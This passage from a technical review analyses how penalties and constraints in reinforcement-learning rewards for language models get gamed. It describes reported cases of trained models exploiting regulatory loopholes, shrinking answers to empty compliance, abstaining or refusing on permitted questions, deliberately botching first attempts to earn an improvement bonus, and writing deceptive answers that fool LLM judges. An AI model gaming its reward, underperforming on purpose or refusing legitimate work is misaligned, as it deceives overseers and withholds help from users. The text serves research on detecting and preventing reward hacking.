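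On the simulated tasks, removing the credit for required steps and the few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour made the penalty's results inconsistent between seeds. This ablation removed whole components and didn't compare different sizes of penalty and credit. According to the paper, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the planning, experiments and writing under the authors' direction. This makes an independent replication more valuable than usual.

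### Penalties for skipping needed reasoning

A model can also harm its own answers by reasoning too little or too much. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, trained small guard models that check a user's request against a list of rules supplied by a company. For each rule, the guard labels the case as easy or hard, decides whether to write out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. Part of the reward depends only on the label and the decision:

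| The guard's label and decision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hard, and it reasons | +1 |
| Easy, but it reasons anyway | −1 |
| Easy, and it skips reasoning on a case with an easy reference label | +1 |
| Easy, and it skips reasoning on a case with a hard reference label | −1.5 |

The researchers describe this as punishing missed reasoning more than wasted reasoning. However, the guard can avoid both penalties by labeling every case hard and reasoning about it, which always earns +1. If a case has probability p of a hard reference label, skipping reasoning earns 1 − 2.5p on average. Changing the penalty for missed reasoning from −1.5 to −1 would make that 1 − 2p, which is still never more than 1. With either penalty, this part of the reward therefore never favors skipping over reasoning.

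The incentive to skip comes from another part of the reward. Whenever the guard reasons, the training program also samples a verdict without reasoning and compares the two. Reasoning scores +1.5 if it corrects a wrong verdict and −1.25 if it changes a right verdict to a wrong one. If both verdicts are wrong, the score is −0.75. If both are right, it is +1, or +0.8 when the reference label is easy. A judge of reasoning quality then adjusts these scores.

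Spoiling a verdict gets the heaviest penalty, but relative to reasoning that changes nothing, it loses about as much as a correction gains. Before the quality adjustment, a correction gains 1.5 − (−0.75) = 2.25. Spoiling a verdict loses 2.25 on a case with a hard label and 2.05 on a case with an easy one.

In the ablation, guards trained without this comparison of verdicts reasoned on nearly every case by about step 60. Guards trained with it reasoned on 25% of cases, or 37% when the researchers also used the quality judge. On a 100-point scale that combines missed violations with false alarms, the guard that reasoned on 37% of cases scored 80.0, about the same as those that always reasoned, and the one that reasoned on 25% scored 78.1. The ablation isolates the value of checking whether reasoning changed the verdict, but it doesn't compare a penalty of −1.5 with one of −1.

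The penalty for spoiling verdicts did not make spoiled verdicts rare, either. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts in the Gemma model's reasoned cases, where the larger gains came from, and spoiled about 17%. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the program samples the two verdicts independently.

### A comparison that would isolate unequal rates

Li and Shi provide the clearest evidence that penalising a specific harm can reduce it, because they also trained an otherwise similar agent without the penalties. Their comparison does not show whether b should be larger than a. Maura-Rivero and colleagues came closer to answering that question by varying one rate at a time, but runs that should have been equivalent differed by as much as the reported improvement.

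A direct test would train several advisors from the same checkpoint, on the same questions and for the same number of updates, and change only the two rates:

| Version | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint term | 0 | 0 |
| Equal rates | 1 | 1 |
| Equal rates | 3 | 3 |
| Equal rates | 5 | 5 |
| Unequal rates | 1 | 5 |
| Hinge penalty only | 0 | 4 |

The version with rates of 1 and 5 puts more total weight on the constraint than the version with both rates at 1, so doing less harm would not be enough to show that unequal rates are useful. The three equal-rate versions show how much task reward the policy gives up for each reduction in harm. Unequal rates are useful if they produce less harm than equal rates at the same task reward. The last version keeps the same extra penalty on violations but gives no bonus for help, so comparing it with the unequal version shows the effect of the bonus.

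The constraint score has to take more than two values on each question, because otherwise a single weight can reproduce any pair of rates. The developer should therefore use questions that the frozen model solves only some of the time, and run the model several times on each piece of advice. The training program should subtract the group's mean reward but not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would remove part of the difference between the versions.

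The developer should report the share of right answers spoiled and the share of wrong answers corrected separately, and should also rerun the frozen model without advice to see how many answers change by chance. If one version spoils 5% of right answers and another spoils 4%, each version needs about 3,400 initially right answers for the difference to be twice its standard error, assuming independent samples. The hint experiment had about 900 to 970 such answers per model. The developer should also train each version with several seeds.

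## Meeting the requirement without doing the task

Even if the scorer scores every answer correctly, a policy can earn a high reward for answers the developer doesn't want. The asymmetric rule only adds two numbers, so a slightly harmful or nearly empty answer can have the highest total. Most remedies are small changes to the rule, but each has a drawback.

### Violations worth paying for

The rule subtracts b points for each unit of shortfall, so violating the constraint increases the total reward whenever the gain in task reward is larger than the penalty. Suppose a cautious piece of advice gets a grade of 6 and has no effect on the frozen model. A more confident piece gets a 9 but lowers the model's chance of success by five percentage points, so s = −0.5. With b = 5, the confident advice loses 2.5 points and still has the higher total, 6.5 to 6. For the cautious advice to have the higher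 total, b must be above 6, which is the difference in grades (3) divided by the shortfall (0.5).

Small violations are the hardest to deter. If the confident advice lowered the chance of success by only one point, b would have to be above 30. The multiplier from constrained optimisation gives the penalty rate needed at the optimum, but a rate this high would also penalise advice that had no effect. With a = 1 and b = 30, noise from measuring success over only eight runs would lower the score of such advice by more than 28 points on average, nearly three times the whole range of grades.

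A developer can instead add a fixed penalty for any violation, however small. With grades from 0 to 10, a penalty of 10 puts every violating answer below every compliant one. But with that much noise, advice with no effect looks harmful about 40% of the time, so the fixed penalty alone would lower its score by an average of 4 points.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested much heavier penalties in SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated settings such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Each setting has written rules and a points scheme. In 32 of them, the rules are real regulations, reconstructed as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. The policy wrote plans for scoring well, another language model simulated the outcomes, and reinforcement learning favoured the plans that scored best. Without being told to look for loopholes,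 the policy produced plans that matched 61% of the loopholes regulators had later closed.

The points schemes include both gains and penalties. In the social media setting, for example, a user gains 1 point per 1,000 views, loses 10 if the platform removes a post and 100 if it suspends the account. Liu and colleagues multiplied only the penalties, by factors from 0 to 20, which is close to raising b while keeping a fixed. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the policy still found roughly the same share of the known loopholes, including most of them at twenty times the original penalties.

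The experiment doesn't show that the policy accepted the higher penalty. The training program ranked the plans in each group and gave every valid plan a reward between 0.5 and 2, so a penalty could change a valid plan's rank but could not reduce its reward below 0.5. Many loopholes also incurred no penalty, so multiplying the penalty by twenty had no effect on them. In the airline setting, one plan recommended booking a cheap flight with a connection in the city the traveller wanted to visit, then skipping the second leg. The airline could punish this by suspending frequent flyer accounts, so the plan advised against linking one to the booking.

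The measure also counts a loophole as found even if only one plan used it. Heavier penalties may therefore have made some loopholes less common without preventing their discovery.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a rule after each successful exploit to close the loophole. They did this for 100 rounds in five settings, and the policy kept finding more loopholes. Some later plans followed the wording of a new rule but used the same underlying trick. The rules also became so restrictive that, by the last round, only 17% of plans passed in the airline setting and none passed in the other four.

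### Collecting surplus compliance

If a is positive and s has no upper limit, the policy can keep raising its reward by complying more than anyone needs. Suppose a developer wants every answer to cite at least two sources and defines s as the number of sources minus two. The scorer counts only real, relevant sources. Each source after the third makes the answer harder to read and lowers its grade by 0.3. The last three columns show the total reward under different rules.

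| Answer | Grade | s | a = 1 | a = 1, with s capped at +1 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sources | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 sources | 8 | +1 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 13 sources | 5 | +11 | 16 | 6 | 5 |

With a = 1 and no cap, the answer with 13 sources wins easily, although it is the least useful. It would beat the answer with three sources at any a above 0.3.

Setting a = 0 removes the incentive, but it also removes any reward for a safety margin. A policy that cites exactly two sources misses the requirement if one of them is unsuitable. A ceiling keeps some reward for a margin, but the developer has to decide how much compliance is enough. The policy may also give up task reward to reach the ceiling. Once every answer in a group has reached it, the constraint term no longer distinguishes between them.

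A ceiling also has to be low enough to take effect. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately superficial reward, based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words regardless of whether the answer was right. The reward for length stopped rising at about 308 words, but the program cut answers off at 256 tokens. The trained model's answers averaged 193 words, because the token limit stopped them before they could reach the ceiling.

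The average answer grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half. The prompt asked for the verdict on the last line, so the cut-off probably removed it from many answers. On 320 test questions, the share of answers with a readable verdict fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and the share with a correct one fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Of the readable verdicts, 65.7% were correct, up from 55.6%, but only about 35 remained.

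This reward had no positivity requirement, so the experiment doesn't test the asymmetric rule. It does show that rewarding a surplus can keep the model from doing the task. Sahoo and Shenk suggest stopping the length reward below the token limit and asking for the verdict first. The second change is easy to make, but it makes the model commit to a verdict before it has written any reasoning.

### Complying by saying very little

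A hinge penalty is zero for any answer that contains nothing objectionable, including a blank one. Blank advice leaves the frozen model's chance of success unchanged, so it has s = 0 and meets the requirement exactly. Only the task reward trains the policy to write something useful, and it can't do that if it measures only compliance.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *LIFT* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, an existing set of requests with constraints that a program can check. An answer got a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and almost nothing otherwise, whether or not it did what the user asked. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward rose to its maximum and stayed high. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more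 than four times. The policy wrote "China" and received the full reward. The program had checked the constraint correctly, since a one-word answer can't repeat a word.

Goldstein and colleagues also trained the same model on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, where each task is to write a document on a given topic. The constraints include the points that each section must cover, and a language model checks whether they are covered. During this training, the median answer length stayed between 389 and 534 words. At the end of the IFTrain run, 38% of answers were under 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1, while no answers did so with LIFT-Train.

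Requests for documents naturally lead to longer answers, so the researchers also tested a version without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's. Answers didn't collapse in that version either. It still asked for documents, and its topics differed from IFTrain's, so the content constraints are the most likely explanation but not the only possible one.

Requiring content made the model improve less at following simple constraints. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on four public benchmarks after 180 steps. The first two check simple constraints like IFTrain's, and the other two use broader requirements.

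| Benchmark | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

The content checks also require a judge, which takes more compute to run than a simple program and can make mistakes. When Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with human labels, the judge had accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had marked as failing a constraint.

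A minimum length would take less compute to check, but it would penalise good short answers and wouldn't guarantee any content. The IFTrain policy, when asked for nested quotation marks and the solution to a counting problem, wrote a long series of ascending numbers in quotation marks and also received the full reward.

### Abstaining to avoid the penalty

Silence can be the better choice when it scores zero and an attempt risks a heavy penalty. Suppose a piece of advice has s = +2 if it works and s = −2 if it backfires. With a = 1, b = 5 and no task reward, giving the advice has a higher expected reward than silence only if it works more than five times in six. If the advice also receives a grade of 4 and silence receives 0, the threshold falls to 50%. Raising b to 20 then raises the threshold to 86%.

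If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0, a policy maximizes its average score by answering only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This general rule is well known in statistics, and following it can be what a developer wants. It becomes a problem when the policy stops answering questions that it would have got right.

On one logic puzzle in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), training with a penalty cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8%, but abstentions rose from zero to 70.3%. The remaining responses, which include all the correct ones, fell from 51.6% to 21.9%. In another example from the paper, wrong answers fell from 93.8% to 9.4% and accuracy rose to 42.2%.

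#### When silence spreads to easy questions

The threshold applies to each question separately, but the same parameters control the model's behaviour on all of them. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on a test set of 500 easy questions. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

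All three runs collapsed in this way. When Che and colleagues removed the effect of the reward on the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. So the penalty for failing hard questions had taught the model not to answer easy ones.

The KL penalty didn't prevent this. If a reference model answers 88% of questions, a policy that never answers receives a penalty of only β · ln(1/0.12), which is about 0.02 points at β = 0.01. A policy that has almost stopped answering also has almost no gradient towards answering or away from it. If p is the probability of answering, the gradients of the reward and of the KL penalty with respect to the logit that controls p both contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001.

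A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 updates. Few developers would keep training a model that long after it had stopped answering.

GRPO also distorts the threshold once answers become rare. If only one response in a group attempts the question, standardisation cancels out the size of the penalty, so the update discourages a wrong answer as strongly as it would encourage a right one. The effective threshold is then 50%, even if the developer chose λ = 4.5 to make the model answer only when it is more than 82% confident.

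#### Keeping the policy answering

Developers can get a useful warning that a policy may stop attempting a task by comparing the average reward for attempts with the reward for a safe response at the start of training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this in *Honesty Is a Race* on school mathematics, code and logic problems. In each task, the policy could attempt something that a checker would verify or choose a safe response with a fixed reward. In the mathematics task, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for silence, attempts would therefore earn more on average than silence as long as λ was below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. The policy never largely gave up on attempts in runs where they initially earned more than the safe response. When they initially earned less, the policy usually abandoned them unless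 its success rate rose quickly enough.

If b is five times a, a policy that gets no other reward for answering would need to be right about 83% of the time to pass this test. A developer could leave hard questions out of the training data until the policy passes, but then the policy wouldn't learn when to abstain on them.

Another option is to start with a small penalty and raise it later. Bottman and Oblomkov tried something similar on the harder version of their logic task, rewarding attempts generously at first and then reducing the reward. Afterwards, the policy still made the attempt on at least 67% of the relevant problems in all three runs. With the lower reward from the start, this share fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% after 160 steps. However, the early phase of the schedule tolerates more failed attempts, and the developer has to track the success rate to know when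 to change the reward. Rewarding attempts too much can also backfire. Two code models could get a larger reward for finding a bug than for calling a program correct, and when the average reward for trying was three times as high, they called about half of all correct programs buggy.

A developer can also penalize abstaining, and the score for abstaining matters as much as the penalty for errors. If abstaining loses 2 points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 5, answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold is the same when a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining scores 0, so the penalty for abstaining has cancelled the whole effect of the larger penalty for errors. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives a fixed reward for abstaining, which the developer adjusts to control how often the model abstains.

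The legal experiment shows how easily a penalty could make this worse. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never giving a verdict is optimal under their superficial reward, but an equally long answer with a verdict would score just as high. Omitting the verdict scored higher only once the length limit meant that a verdict took space from words that raised the reward. Their main proposal is to add a correctness term of +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, with a weight above 2. At the original model's accuracy of 55.6%, a verdict would then earn an average of 0.11 times that weight. If wrong verdicts counted double, the average would be −0.33 times the weight, and giving no verdict would score higher. They also suggest a penalty of at least 0.5 for leaving out the verdict, which needs no answer key, but a guess would avoid it just as well as a reasoned conclusion.

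Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The policy must answer every question, and the system also produces a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the system withholds answers whose confidence is too low. The reward for confidence is

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this is highest when c equals the true chance of being right.

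On its own, this reward creates a new way to cheat. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports this accurately averages 0.79, but one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets 1. The researchers therefore add a larger reward for correctness. When that reward has a weight of 2, the averages become 1.39 and 1. In their runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered after filtering rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

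The method needs reference answers during training and a reliable confidence estimate afterwards. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test whether the model could state it in words. An advisor trained this way would also keep writing harmful advice, so safety would depend on the filter catching it.

### Refusing everything

A policy can also give one stock refusal to every request. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately encouraged this in models that answer questions about images. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, whether or not the request was harmful. A larger model compared the policies' answers from before and after reinforcement learning. It judged 62% to 75% of answers worse after training with GRPO, depending on the policy's size. For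 an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, it judged 86.1% of answers to harmless requests worse.

This doesn't test the asymmetric rule either, because it rewarded refusal directly instead of leaving it at zero. Since GRPO's standardisation removes the size of the gap between two rewards, this reward was extreme more because it didn't depend on the request than because of the +5.

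A less artificial reward in the same study scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. Even with a 32-billion-parameter model, training on this reward made 54.9% of answers worse. Comparing answers with reference answers reduced this to 26.4%, but this requires labelled data. A separate limit on refusals, like the second budget in Han's experiment, addresses the problem more directly. It requires a set of harmless requests and a scorer that reliably recognises refusals, and it can make the policy comply with some borderline requests that it should have refused.

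## Exploiting errors in the scorer

A policy can hack a reward even when every score is correct, but real scorers also make mistakes. For a positivity requirement, the most damaging mistake is a positive score for an answer that does harm. Some errors change each time the scorer scores the same answer. A developer can average these away, and under the asymmetric rule they can make the policy more cautious. Other errors recur whenever an answer has a certain feature, and the policy tends to learn to exploit them during training.

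### Random error and safety margins

Suppose each reading of the constraint score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An answer whose true score is 0.5σ below zero gets a positive reading, and so passes, whenever the error exceeds 0.5σ, which happens 31% of the time. Averaging 16 readings reduces the standard deviation of the error to σ/4. The same answer is then two standard deviations below zero and passes only 2.3% of the time.

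Errors of this kind can be large. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 grade short stories out of 100. Independent grades for the same task had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take about 20 gradings of every story.

As the earlier example with eight runs showed, random errors lower an answer's average reward when b is greater than a. For an answer with a true score of exactly zero, the positive readings contribute an average of about 0.4σ and the negative readings about −0.4σ (the exact factor is 1/√(2π)). The average constraint term is therefore

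0.4aσ − 0.4bσ = −0.4(b − a)σ

With a = 1 and b = 5, the loss is 1.6σ. In the eight-run example, σ was 2.5 units, so the formula gives a loss of 4.0 points. The exact loss was slightly lower, at 3.9 points, because a success rate measured over eight runs isn't quite normally distributed.

The policy can recover most of this loss by exceeding the requirement. At a true score of σ, only 16% of readings are negative, and the loss from noise falls to 0.08(b − a)σ. The asymmetry therefore encourages a safety margin that the developer did not ask for.

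How large a margin is worthwhile depends on how much task reward it takes. Raising the true score by one small unit gains b when the reading is negative and a when it is positive, so on average it gains

a + (b − a) · probability of a negative reading

The policy should keep raising s until this rate falls to the task reward lost per unit. With a = 1 and b = 5, and a constant loss of task reward per unit, the best true scores are:

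| Task reward lost per unit of s | Best true score with noise |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1.15σ |
| 2 | +0.67σ |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.67σ |

Without noise, the best score would be zero in every row. Noise produces a margin only when the loss per unit is below the midpoint of the two rates, which is 3 here. Above the midpoint, the best score is slightly below zero, because some readings of a violating answer are positive, so the higher rate doesn't apply to them. A developer who needs a margin should therefore subtract a constant from the score instead of relying on noise.

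### Errors that repeat

Averaging does not remove an error that is the same in every reading. Suppose a judge adds 3 to the constraint score of any advice written in a confident tone. Confident advice with a true score of −2 then gets +1. With a = 1 and b = 5, the error raises its constraint term from −10 to +1, a gain of 11 points. If both rates were 1, the gain would be only 3. A heavier penalty deters violations that the scorer detects, but it also increases the gain from violations that are scored as compliance.

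Training amplifies repeatable errors in the scorer because it adds up many small updates. Random errors may favour confident advice in one batch and cautious advice in the next, so they partly cancel. Over 100 updates, independent errors with a standard deviation of σ typically add up to about 10σ, whereas a repeatable error of only 0.5σ adds up to 50σ. If the repeatable error favours confident advice, the policy also samples such advice more often as training proceeds, which gives the error more chances to affect later updates.

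A model that learns to exploit a scorer's error on a few prompts can also exploit it on many others. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, using either known answers or a judge's verdicts to determine the reward. When they used only a fifth of the problems, the gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones widened a lot with known answers, but much less with the judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because each problem needs particular skills while the same exploitable errors appear in all of them.

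*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an idea of how much of a score can come from one repeatable error. A model first learned to imitate answers that a teacher had written to satisfy a rubric, and then trained by reinforcement learning on a judge's rubric scores for science questions. It increasingly received high scores for claiming to satisfy the rubric without providing the required content. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

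That is an average loss of about 0.57 for each flagged answer. The stricter instruction may have caused some of this loss by making the judge too harsh. A second model went through on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning, which means it trained on the teacher's feedback about the model's own answers. Its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search flagged just 1.7% of its answers, so the small loss is weak evidence about whether the regrading was fair.

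### Judges that reason before scoring

A natural remedy is a better judge, such as one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without reasoning on general requests that have no checkable answer. They had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9 as the gold standard, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned only the score, while the reasoning judges first imitated the larger model's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

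Each judge supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold-standard judge, which was not used in this training, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. This separates the score that training optimised from the score it was meant to improve.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. This happened with every size of judge, although larger ones delayed the fall. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising too, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

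A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters learned to write deceptive answers that didn't do what the user asked but still received high scores from the gold-standard judge. The scores looked like success until the researchers read 100 of the answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the judge still failed to detect it. On the science questions, by contrast, one added instruction exposed much of the problem.

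The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers, the Llama policy beat the baseline model in 89.6% of comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, the Llama policy won 39.1% of comparisons. The other two policies scored lower on the benchmark.

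A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted its performance in training. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard. Yet policies trained on the larger judge's scores ended with low gold-standard scores, while those trained on the smaller judge's ended with high ones. The test set contained ordinary answers from other models, while training pushes a policy towards unusual answers that the judge has never seen.

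Training the reasoning judges to imitate the gold standard's reasoning was essential. Without this, policies scored well only with their own judge. Giving a non-reasoning judge detailed rubrics written by the gold-standard model raised its agreement to 89.7, but policies still learned to exploit it. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained on another model's reasoning picks up that model's mistakes along with its skill, so a policy that exploits the smaller judge also exploits the larger one. If so, a developer who uses a second model to check for reward hacking should choose one that wasn't used to train the first, and should still read a sample of the answers. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that even a separately trained model can share the weakness, at least if it comes from the same company.

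### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to help the judge by showing it an argument against each answer. In their form of *debate*, the same policy writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem as the solver, then argues against it as the critic. A frozen judge then decides whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of eight independent verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest.

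The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the policy started from a version of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers measured accuracy against known answers and trained one comparison model directly on those answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, but it made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and 30% of the way through training about 90% of solutions contained the same kind of deceptive commentary. Averaging eight verdicts did not prevent this, which is expected if the judge made the same mistake each time. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This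 is useful because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic may not account for all of the delay in exploitation. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that learns more slowly takes longer to exploit its judge. Training with the judge alone at the same reduced rate would show how much of the delay came from slower learning. The comparison is based on three runs without a critic and four with one.

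Debate also gives the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but did not help with the standard judge.

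A developer could use debate to measure s by having the critic argue that an answer does harm. The asymmetric rule would then magnify false accusations as well as true ones. With a = 1 and b = 5, a false accusation that lowers the reported score from +1 to −1 takes 6 points from a harmless answer. Mathematics is also a favourable test, because each problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions.

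### Updating the scorer during training

Another approach is to replace the scorer's judgements before the policy has exploited them for long. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, using a copy of the same small model as the grader and Claude Opus 4.1 to simulate a human expert with limited time. Training on the small grader's scores improved the stories at first, but within a few hundred steps Opus's grades began to fall while the small grader's kept rising.

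Training with the original grader achieved 8% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's grades. Rewriting the grader's instructions after fresh expert feedback achieved up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the expert gradings. Retraining the grader on new expert feedback at regular intervals achieved about 80% with up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training, and the full improvement with 3 times fewer. Graders that learned from the expert's full written comments were much more robust than those that learned only from its scores.

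Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse the damage once a policy had over-optimised against its grader, so timing matters. For a positivity requirement, a developer would want the expert to focus on answers with scores just above zero, where a small error changes the rate. The method also depends on the expert being right. The expert here was another language model, so the experiment can't detect the expert's own errors.

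### When the policy can lower its own baseline

The constraint score, s, often measures improvement over a baseline. If the baseline is the policy's own unaided performance, the policy can raise s by making that performance worse. Suppose a model writes a program, sees the result and revises it, and s is the quality of the revision minus that of the first attempt. If both versions have a quality of 0.8, s is zero, but if the first has 0.3 and the revision 0.8, s is +0.5, even though the finished program is no better.

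This has happened in practice. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write code that reproduces a chart from an image, and then to correct the code after seeing the chart it draws. One version of their reward was

R₂ + γR₁ + η, if R₂ is greater than R₁

R₂ + γR₁, otherwise

where R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the first and second attempts. They found that the bonus η led the model to make its first attempts deliberately poor. Their best results came from scoring only the final attempt.

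Including R₁ in the reward does little to prevent this, because any improvement earns the whole bonus. A model that can reliably write code scoring 0.8 can earn the bonus by lowering its first attempt to 0.79, which loses only 0.01γ. A constraint term proportional to R₂ − R₁ would stop tiny improvements from earning the whole bonus, but under the asymmetric rule it would create a strong incentive to make the first attempt worse. While s is negative, lowering the first attempt's score by one unit adds b units of reward. With b = 5, the developer would have to give R₁ a weight of at least 5 elsewhere in the reward to cancel the gain.

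Stopping the update from rewarding a lower baseline is safer. In the first stage of their final method, Tang and colleagues sample one first attempt, have the model write several revisions of it, and train only on the revisions. Every revision has the same baseline, and the update doesn't directly change the probability of the first attempt. First attempts still improved during this stage. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains the revision while a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to what the original model would write.

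The simplest remedy is to measure the baseline with a frozen copy of the model, which later updates can't make worse, but this baseline becomes easier to beat as the policy improves. Hatamizadeh and colleagues instead used a slowly moving average, in which the original baseline still makes up half of the average after about 690 updates. If the policy's unaided performance declines and stays low, the average eventually falls too. A developer who uses a moving baseline should therefore also test the policy's unaided performance on a fixed set of questions. If that performance falls while s rises, the apparent improvement may come from a lower baseline.

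Some baselines don't depend on the policy. For the advisor, the baseline is the frozen model's success rate without advice, which the advisor can't change. *RECIPE* (2026) uses another such baseline to train a model that continues a list of steps in a practical task. Its scorer compares the whole list with narration from instructional videos, so a policy could score well by paraphrasing the steps it was given. *RECIPE* therefore subtracts the score of the given steps alone and divides by the remaining room for improvement. If the given steps score 0.6 out of 1 and the full list scores 0.7, the relative progress is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. A continuation that makes less progress than a chosen threshold gets a penalty proportional to the shortfall.

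### Learning flagged behaviour in separate parameters

Penalising only the violations that a scorer detects can favour the ones it misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called GRAFT, in which the detector does not affect an answer's reward. GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to a frozen model. Answers that the detector flags update only one set, while all other answers update both. After training, the developer deletes the set that learned from the flagged answers, hoping to remove the unwanted behaviour with it.

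Since a flagged answer keeps its full reward during training, the policy gains nothing by evading the detector. The researchers suggest that this also reduces exploration, because if a detectable form of cheating already earns a high reward, other forms have less of an advantage and may never develop. They also train the model on separate tasks with only the remaining set switched on, to keep it useful after the deletion.

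A test of GRAFT on Qwen3-8B used arithmetic puzzles that allowed several kinds of cheating, only one of which the detector could recognise. Before the deletion, the model cheated in that way on up to 38% of attempts, but afterwards it almost never cheated in any way. On a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

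Ward and colleagues report that GRAFT often does worse on the main task than a penalty does. Useful skills may end up in the parameters that the developer deletes, and a policy that cheats on every attempt never produces an honest answer to learn from. The method also fails if what the model learns from detected violations doesn't extend to undetected ones. The detectors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules with simple blind spots, not language-model judges, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail. They did not measure how often penalties fail in ordinary training. Their largest test, with a 32-billion-parameter model, used imitation instead of reinforcement learning and ran each method only once.

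GRAFT also uses only a yes-or-no flag, so it can't by itself distinguish slight from severe harm. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several detectors could use some for penalties and others for deciding which parameters to update. A graded constraint score would suit penalties, while a detector that the policy could easily learn to evade would be better suited to choosing parameters.
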